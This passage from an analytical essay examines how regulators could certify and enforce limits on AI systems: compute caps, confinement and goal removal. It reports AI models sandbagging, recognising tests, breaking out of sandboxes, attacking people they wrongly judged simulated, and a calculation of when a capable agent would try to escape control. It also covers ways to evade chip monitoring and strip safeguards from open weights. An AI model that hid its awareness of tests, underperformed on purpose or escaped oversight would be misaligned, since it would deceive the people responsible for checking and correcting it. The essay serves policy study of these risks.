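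This calculation changes if harm has a ceiling. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing further makes the fall no worse. If the worst possible harm in the example were 6, the required chance of success would drop from 89% to 50%. The calculation also leaves out the value of the two extra years, when people would be alive and researchers could work on the problem.

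Another objection is that an early disaster may not prevent larger ones. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, they should, because that reduces the total harm, even though the first attack will then be on the town, which is larger. Similarly, developers might repair an AI system after a small disaster and go on to cause a large one.

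Cappelen and colleagues reply that later AI disasters are not certain, and that an early one might lead people to prevent them. But they also argue that people and institutions may learn too slowly from failures to keep up with AI. This would weaken the case for accepting an early disaster as a warning.

The best defense of affordance restriction is that it can also reduce the harm when a failure occurs. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because a climber can use them to get higher and also grab them while falling. Similarly, an AI system that develops bad goals can do less damage if it has no bank account and no connection to a power grid. If restrictions cut the harm to a tenth, a failure at a power of 27 does 2.7 units of harm, slightly less than the 3 units from an unrestricted failure at a power of 3. This works only if the restrictions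 hold when something else goes wrong.

The argument is therefore strongest against measures that make AI look safe enough to attract more investment but do little to limit the damage when they fail.

### Observations that would favour each model

Researchers could test the models by giving increasingly capable systems the same restricted permissions in a simulated environment. To test the removal of goals, they could train larger and larger predictors without rewarding them for the effects of their answers.

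| Measurement | Threshold model | Product model | Coupled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that a restricted system can do as ability rises | Stays near zero | Rises in step with ability | Rises faster than ability |
| Access, money or helpers that nobody gave the system | None | None | Increase with ability |
| Harm as developers gradually loosen a restriction | Stays near zero, then jumps | Rises steadily | Rises steadily |
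| Preferences in larger predictors | Stay below the danger line | Do not increase with ability | Increase with ability, if goals are coupled too |

Counting new access, money and helpers is probably the most useful measurement, because it does not require a scale for intelligence. Whether harm rises "faster than ability" depends on how researchers measure ability.

When no harm has occurred, it is hard to tell whether a restriction will keep holding or the systems are still too weak to get around it. *Claude Mythos #3* judges that Mythos fit the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking ability had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden change if researchers count only complete successes. The AI Security Institute's network simulations also record how many steps of an attack each model completes,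 which can reveal progress before any model finishes the whole attack.

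## What evidence could certify each limit

An inspector certifying any of the three limits needs something to measure directly. For a capability limit, that could be chips, research activity or the ability of finished models. For affordance restriction, it is the barriers around the system. For goal removal, it is the system's behaviour, its training records and the inside of its network.

### Counting chips

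A limit on computing power is the easiest to check from outside, because training a large model takes many chips, which fill buildings, draw power and give off heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three jobs: checking that registered data centres follow the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to registered data centres, and finding unregistered chips.

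Inspectors should be able to monitor registered sites. They can install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a training job to see whether it matches its declaration. If doubts remain, they can switch the site off. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and only three firms make the fast memory the chips need.

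Unregistered chips are the weak point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that even after more tracing, about a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because their large cooling plants look odd on such small buildings. One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. MIRI's figure of two years for 16 H100s to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in its draft agreement, shows what a missed site could do:

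| Hidden site | What might give it away | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | About 4 months |

A computing site just small enough for satellites to miss could exceed MIRI's compute ceiling in just over a day. The same site would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. A high ceiling is much easier to certify than a low one, but it leaves a smaller margin of safety.

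These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

An evader might not need a large site. MIRI's draft already prohibited spreading a large training run across many small sites, but an inspector who found one site below the 16-chip limit would have had little proof that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a second limit, on memory. Any site with more than 1,280 GB of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each, would also have to register. Without this limit, a site could use chips with more memory for their speed than an H100, stay under the computing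 limit, and still do a useful share of the work.

MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. There would be tens of thousands of sites, and each would need visits from technicians who might report it. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so better training methods could overturn it.

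### Checking for forbidden research

Counting chips gives little evidence about research, which a long-lasting cap would also have to restrict. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, each took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. That is less than half of what MIRI's draft would let anyone own without registering. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

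Scher lists 28 possible checks and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so governments know roughly whom to watch and whom to reward for coming forward. At registered companies, automated tools could read code and experiment logs and alert a human inspector only when they found a likely violation.

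Inspectors could also review every large training run for methods that nobody had used before the ban. A secret laboratory might still discover such a method on a few chips, but it would risk exposure by using the method on the registered clusters, which would include the world's largest.

These checks weaken once AI systems can do the research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any people, so it would have few potential whistleblowers. Scher remains unsure how well countries could verify a research ban. A clean report would show that registered organisations appeared to comply and that nobody had found an unregistered one, which is much weaker than showing that no forbidden research had taken place.

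### Measuring ability itself

Even a perfect count of operations would not show how capable the resulting model is. One alternative is to measure how well the model predicts text after pretraining, the stage before developers train it with rewards. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and a better predictor would have a lower loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

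Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most obvious is that loss misses everything a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but they scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

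In the same account, Kaplan warns that developers could make the number worse on purpose with almost no loss of capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one piece of text in 1,000 contains a Z, and the developer makes the model give each of those pieces a probability *e*¹⁰⁰ times too small. The average loss rises by 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1, although the model can still do almost everything it could before.

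A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues likewise think a limit on loss would be useful as part of a larger set of rules.

Tests of the finished model cover whatever it learned from rewards. To assess the danger of biological weapons, for example, evaluators can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this design.

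A long run of failures is good evidence that a model rarely succeeds at a task with the tools and prompts the testers used, but better scaffolding might raise the success rate. This is one reason to accept Scher's judgement that nobody can yet put an upper bound on a model's abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

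An argument that a model is safe can be wrong even if the tests behind it are accurate. Google DeepMind used tests to argue that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company reasoned that causing such harm would require both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled people, and that the model lacked at least one of these. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months checking the argument and doubted that severe harm requires both. In 2012, for instance, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes without any stealth.

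Barrett and colleagues also found that the company had not defined severe harm or made clear whether the assessed system included tools and scaffolding. The company also had not explained what would make its conclusion out of date, although developers keep working to improve some of the abilities that the model was supposed to lack.

Outside reviewers also depend on developers for access. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions may be reasonable, but they leave readers to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself considered ambiguous.

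### When a model suspects a test

Tests of ability work only if the model is trying. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that models can increasingly recognise tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and so look weak enough to satisfy a capability cap. It could also hide a harmful goal by pretending to be cooperative.

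AI models now commonly consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which signals inside the network linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. These made up 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models.

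cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a regulator cannot correct the test results for it. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding their awareness.

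The uncertainty also affects comparisons between models. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. But they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour and deserves more weight, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. It gave invalid grounds for this belief, and it often attacked even in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour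 as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as fake.

### Testing a confined system

To certify confinement, an inspector would list every channel between the system and the outside world, check the settings of each and hire specialists to look for channels missing from the list. A clean result would show that these specialists found no way out in the time they had. It would be stronger evidence if they had different skills and worked independently, but it would not prove that none existed.

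Operators can also be wrong about their own setup. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models reached outside systems from tests that were supposed to be offline. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the cases because it left out some tests that also had internet access. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An inspector should therefore test the connections directly rather than rely on the operator's description.

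Testers can also measure how often a model steps outside its limits. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

These rates describe how the models behave, not how strong the barriers are in normal use, and confinement needs barriers that hold whether or not the model tries to cross them. The fall from 39% is large, though greater suspicion of tests could account for part of it. A rate of 3.1% would be high for a system in constant use. If each of 100 tasks carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such step would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%.

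### What the undecidability results rule out

A mathematical proof that a system cannot do harm would be better evidence than a failed attempt to break out. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) showed that no computer program can correctly decide for every possible system whether it can do harm.

The proof assumes that a checker exists that can tell whether any given program will do harm. For any program *T* and input *I*, one can write a new program that first simulates *T* on *I*, which harms nobody, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when *T* finishes on *I*, so the checker's verdict would show whether *T* finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question for every *T* and *I*, so the checker cannot exist.

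*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to current AI agents, which pair a language model with a computer that runs the programs the model requests. Its example is an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if it finishes, a dangerous one. A list of approved tools does not solve this if it includes a code interpreter, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data. The paper extends the point to people, since a chatbot's advice can lead a reader to do what the chatbot could not do itself.

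For any certification method that never approves an unsafe agent, there is a perfectly safe agent that the method cannot approve. This agent keeps checking whether the method has certified it and would do something dangerous if it found that it had. Because the method never approves an unsafe agent, it never certifies this agent, and so the agent never does anything dangerous.

All these results concern methods that must work for every system, but an inspector has to judge only the system at hand and can refuse to approve anything too complicated to judge. Franco and Gershenson call a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. They prove that no guardrail can be both when danger depends on what a program does. But a guardrail that blocks every program is still sound, and for some purposes soundness without completeness is enough.

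If an oracle could answer only by lighting one of two lamps and had no other connection to the outside world, an inspector who had checked the wiring could be confident that it would never send an email, without understanding anything about the model inside. Likewise, the proofs in *Containment Verification* cover only the software around a model. But an inspector who insists on this kind of simplicity will reject many useful systems that would have done no harm.

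Real computers are finite, and Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable if an agent's memory and running time have fixed limits and a program can recognise dangerous requests. An inspector can then simulate the agent until it stops or returns to an earlier state. This is rarely practical. An agent that remembers 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible states, and nobody knows an efficient general shortcut. Franco and Gershenson add that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe as a group, so a certificate should name the other systems an agent may interact with.

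### Looking for goals in behaviour

No instrument detects goals directly, but researchers have tried to infer them from behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose that a robot repeatedly chooses between two doors, and only one leads to its charger. If it picks the charger's door with probability *p*, which is at least one half, its score per choice is

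1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

The score is 0 bits when *p*, the probability that the robot picks the charger's door, is 0.5, because assuming the goal then doesn't help predict the robot's choice. It rises to 0.53 bits when *p* is 0.9 and to 1 bit when the robot always picks that door. With four doors and one charger, a robot that always picked correctly would score 2 bits, because it would be less likely to do so by chance.

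An inspector has to decide which goals to test for. An accurate disease classifier would score highly for the goal of accuracy, which is harmless, but an inspector would want to know whether it also had a goal such as filling hospital beds. Testing for every conceivable goal would not work, because any consistent behaviour fits some goal. The score also covers only the situations the inspector observed, so a system that pursued its goal only when it believed nobody was watching would pass.

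In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) compare what a model achieves with what its skills would allow. They gave models tasks such as measuring blocks and building towers from them, and used smaller tasks to estimate each model's skills. Suppose random choices would earn 20 points, the model could earn 80 by using its skills fully, and it earns 65. Its goal-directedness is then (65 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 75%. Most of the tested models did not use their abilities fully.

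Comparing a model's performance on a main task with what its skills on smaller tasks predict is a useful measure of how hard it works towards a goal that somebody gives it. A low score would not certify that the model had no goals of its own, because a model with a different goal could also score low. Sandbagging would distort the measure too. If the model did badly on the smaller tasks on purpose, the measure would underestimate its skills and overestimate its effort on the main task.

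### Inspecting the training and the network

For a system such as LawZero's Predictor, the training process is more informative than the system's behaviour. An auditor could check that developers followed the rules of consequence-invariant training, under which the effects of the system's answers must not influence how developers train it or which version they keep. Code and logs would be direct evidence, and the auditor could rerun parts of the training to confirm that the logs were genuine. Informal decisions would be harder to check, because a manager could break the rules by quietly keeping the version that customers preferred, which would not require any change to the code.

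A clean audit would show that developers had not rewarded the system for changing the world. It would follow that the system lacked goals only if the assumptions behind the safety bound held. The certificate would also have to specify how people may use the system, because a short program built around it could turn it into an agent.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could provide evidence that does not depend on how a model chooses to behave. Anthropic's audit of test awareness is an early example. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a second model scored how strongly the internal signals connected awareness of the test to a choice. Researchers might use similar tools to look for a hidden preference or plan. Finding one would be a strong reason to refuse certification, but finding none could mean either that the system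 had no goals or that the researchers did not know what its goals looked like inside the network.

### Why safe tests cannot clear a capable planner

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that no safe test could clear an agent that plans over long periods and is capable enough to recognise a test. Such an agent may have a reason to escape human control, because people could otherwise interfere with its plans. To find out whether it would take a real opportunity to escape, testers would have to give it one, and they might not survive the result. If they gave it a fake opportunity, it might recognise the fake and behave well, so good behaviour would not show that the agent was safe.

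A simple calculation shows why a patient agent would wait. Let *t* be the probability that it assigns to being in a test, *G* what it would gain by escaping and *L* what it would lose if testers caught it. Trying to escape is worthwhile only if (1 − *t*)*G* > *tL*, which means that

*t* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

If an agent would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by escaping, it would try to escape only when it put the chance of a test below 10%. A safe test leaves out the real opportunity to escape, so it always differs from reality, and a more capable agent is better at noticing the difference.

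A pass would therefore hardly change a regulator's opinion. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous, that dangerous agents pass 95% of the time and that safe ones always pass. After a pass, the chance the agent is dangerous falls only to about 9.5%.

AISI met this problem in practice in 2026, after giving agents internet access so that its cybersecurity tests would resemble real attacks. In nine of 43 runs, a model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. The tighter controls make the tests safer, but can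 also make them less like the conditions an attacker would face.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planners. Regulators would decide which systems to prohibit by estimating the resources needed to build them, and would control those resources. For these systems, certifying a limit on goals would therefore rely on counting chips and inspecting training.

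The argument has less force for weaker agents, which cannot reliably recognise a test, and does not apply to a predictor that makes no long-term plans. But developers cannot use behavioural tests to distinguish such a predictor from a capable planner imitating one, so to justify an exemption they would need evidence from the training process or from inside the network. If interpretability became good enough to reveal an agent's intentions, testers would not need to give it a real chance to escape, and the dilemma would largely disappear.

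The table compares the evidence available for each strategy:

| | Capability limit | Affordance restriction | Goal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector measures | Chips, training runs, research activity and test scores | Channels, permissions and the results of attempts to break out | Behaviour, training records and signals inside the network |
| What a pass shows | Registered sites follow the rules, and the model failed the tests of dangerous ability | The listed channels follow the rules, sometimes with a proof | Training did not reward effects on the world, and inspectors found no sign of the goals they looked for |
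| How it could be wrong | Hidden chips, more efficient training methods or sandbagging | A missing channel, a wrong setting or harmful use of the answers | A goal that nobody looked for, a concealed goal or one that scaffolding added later |
| Whether the model could mislead the inspector | Not about chips, but possibly in tests of ability | Not about wiring, but possibly in measurements of its behaviour | Easily through behaviour, less easily through training records |
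| When to inspect again | When chips or training methods improve | When the system gets new tools or connections | When developers train it further or change the software around it |

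## How restrictions weaken over time

A restriction can become less effective even if everyone obeys it. Researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, which mainly undermines capability limits. Developers publish the weights of strong models, which mainly undermines affordance restriction and goal removal. Programmers also add tools to models that regulators have already approved, which undermines all three strategies.

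### Better training methods

A cap on training compute weakens over time because better methods and data let developers get more ability from the same number of operations. Researchers describe this change using effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If developers now need a sixth of the operations they needed at that date for the same result, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

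Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate *k*, they compared small and large models within three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight series, because the models in each generation share methods. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year of that improvement through computing alone, a developer would need to multiply the number of operations by *e* to the power of 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about six.

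At that rate, a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow the equivalent of 10²⁶ after ln 100 ÷ ln 6, or about 2.6 years. To hold ability constant, regulators would have to cut the cap sixfold every year:

| Years after the start | Effective compute under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap that would hold ability constant | Time for 16 H100s to match the original 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
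| 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

The last column matters because 16 H100s is the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. To keep the time at two years, regulators would have to lower that limit to two chips after one year, and after two years even one chip would be too many. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects controls on computing to become unworkable eventually if efficiency keeps improving, for instance if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

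A fixed cap on training compute would still slow progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better methods alone would have added about 0.3. Under a fixed cap, a gain as large as the 0.88 units between GPT-4o and GPT-5 would therefore take about three years, compared with 1.6 years at the full rate. A high cap might not slow progress at first. Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, is twice the size that critics of MIRI's chip limit assumed for the largest training runs.

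The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave different values of *k*, and estimates range from no yearly gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold once training with rewards is included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The cap of 10²⁴ would allow the equivalent of 10²⁶ after 6.6 years at twofold a year, or after two years at tenfold.

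MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, about sixtyfold. It measures how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls after some model has reached it, and the estimate depends on subjective weights for the different levels. Catching up is easier than leading because developers can copy known methods and train small models on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation. In Epoch AI's example, a small language model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

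The catch-up rate is more relevant for a cap set below the existing frontier, such as MIRI's, because capped developers can learn from stronger models that already exist. Once they matched the best of those models, they would have nothing stronger to copy, and progress would probably slow.

### Whether a cap would slow the search for better methods

All these rates come from years when computing budgets were growing quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect less progress under a cap. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period and found a combined gain of only 7.9 times.

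They explain this by saying that some methods help more in larger training runs. The biggest example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's summary, its advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as developers spend more on computing. A fixed cap on computing would stop that benefit from growing.

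A cap on training compute could also keep researchers from recognizing good ideas, because a method that works well only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems that do AI research. In its extreme case, better algorithms raise capability only as far as developers have the training compute to use them, so the cap would soon limit the gains from even a leap in research.

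The experimental evidence is suggestive but thin. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from runs of at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs up to 100,000 times larger, and they did not study reinforcement learning.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is less encouraging for supporters of a cap. It catalogued 36 innovations in two leading open models and found that developers could have made about half of them with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Nine needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so researchers could have run them 25,000 times within MIRI's ceiling. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress.

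But inventing a method takes less computing than showing that it works at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed an idea in bigger models. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the typical innovation in this group would use 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

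A cap would therefore probably slow the search for better methods without stopping it, which is why Scher and colleagues pair theirs with a research ban. If the two together cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a training run at the 10²⁴ cap would become equivalent to one of 10²⁶ after about 11 years. Commercial secrecy could also help a little. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that smaller developers may improve more slowly if leading companies keep their methods secret, although they would still catch up eventually if the field shared some of its progress.

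A limit on tested ability does not weaken in this way, because the test stays the same however little computing power a model needed. But the limit becomes harder to enforce, since a violator needs fewer chips every year. Better training methods also do not change a confined system's permissions or a predictor's motives, but they make it cheaper for someone else to train an agent with neither restriction.

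### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over what people let the model do and what goals they train into it, although publishing does not make the model more capable. How soon developers lose this control over models at a given level of ability depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures understate the distance to the true frontier if companies had stronger unreleased models.

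The gap is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compared the best open model with earlier closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Some open models may therefore do better on familiar tests than on new kinds of work.

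On these estimates, a company that restricts its strongest model gains three to ten months before anyone can download something comparable. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was already too late to keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users, two months after Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. By AISI's measure that was somewhat early, since open models would have needed until at least August to match Mythos Preview. But a few months may be enough for defenders to fix the worst flaws, so the delay can still be useful.

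Nobody can recall a published model, because it is an ordinary file that anyone can copy. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett's 2026 paper, which would fit on a single hard drive. Even if every known owner agreed to delete the file, nobody could prove that no copies remained.

Finding the people who run a model is also much harder than finding those who train one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. MIRI proposes to let a site hold up to 1,280 GB of chip memory without registering, which would be enough to hold a terabyte of weights. Hardware still limits how many copies one owner can run at once.

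Software on the developer's computers enforces most limits on a model's actions. It controls which tools the model can call, checks its requests and can suspend an account. Someone who runs a private copy writes their own version of this software and can leave out the checks. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the owner of a copy can train it to stop refusing. Some models don't refuse such requests in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the hacking and hazardous biology tasks it received.

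An owner can add goals by the same means. Further training with rewards for results would push a published predictor towards agency, however carefully its original developer had trained it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that such further training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original run. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% is about 3 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI's draft would require approval for a run of that size, but 16 unmonitored H100s could finish it in about three weeks, if the model fitted in their memory.

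Governments can use a capability limit to forbid stronger models, but a determined lawbreaker can still use the best model already published. Governments can therefore act effectively only before a model is released, and they would need to know by then what it could do, including after other people had modified it.

### Tools and software added after approval

Scaffolding can make a model more capable without changing its weights. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time. It will complete a 100-step task without error in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a program checks each step and catches half of the errors in time to correct them, the rate rises to about 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰).

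Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such gains. They reviewed five kinds of improvement to finished models: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and generating new training data. For each, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain in benchmark results. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. At Ho and colleagues' rate, that equals 11 to 20 months of progress in training methods.

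Those multipliers describe 2023 models, and developers have since built some of the same techniques into training. Step-by-step reasoning was once a prompting technique, but reasoning models now learn it through reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this shift was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made models more expensive to run.

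Developers also train models to work with tools. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training a model it had released three months earlier, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports particularly large improvements in tool use and in tasks with repeated coding and debugging. Such training makes it hard to say how much of a current agent's ability comes from the software around it.

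The software still matters for safety tests. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model could by itself carry out every stage of a cyberattack on a real network, and warns that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in the warning, but the reasoning is sound because an attacker will use whatever tools are available.

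A system can also gain means of action gradually after a regulator has approved it. A travel company might start with a chatbot that only writes text, then let it search for fares, and then let it remember customers and book with their stored cards. Later the company might add a program that restarts the chatbot every hour to look for a cheaper flight. The weights would be the same as on the day of approval, but the system could now spend money and pursue a goal for weeks. Each change is small and makes the product more useful to customers, who will often pay more for a finished task than for advice. A predictor gains means of action in the same way once somebody connects its estimates to a program that acts on them.

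To prevent this, regulators could approve the whole system and require a new review whenever a company adds a tool, a memory or a way to run unattended. This is practical for a few large providers, which can see how customers use the models on their servers, but much less so for outside programmers, who can build scaffolding around any model they can access. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that a wide range of people could enhance frontier models.

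### How gradual, visible and reversible each loss is

| | Better training methods | Published weights | Added tools and software |
|---|---|---|---|
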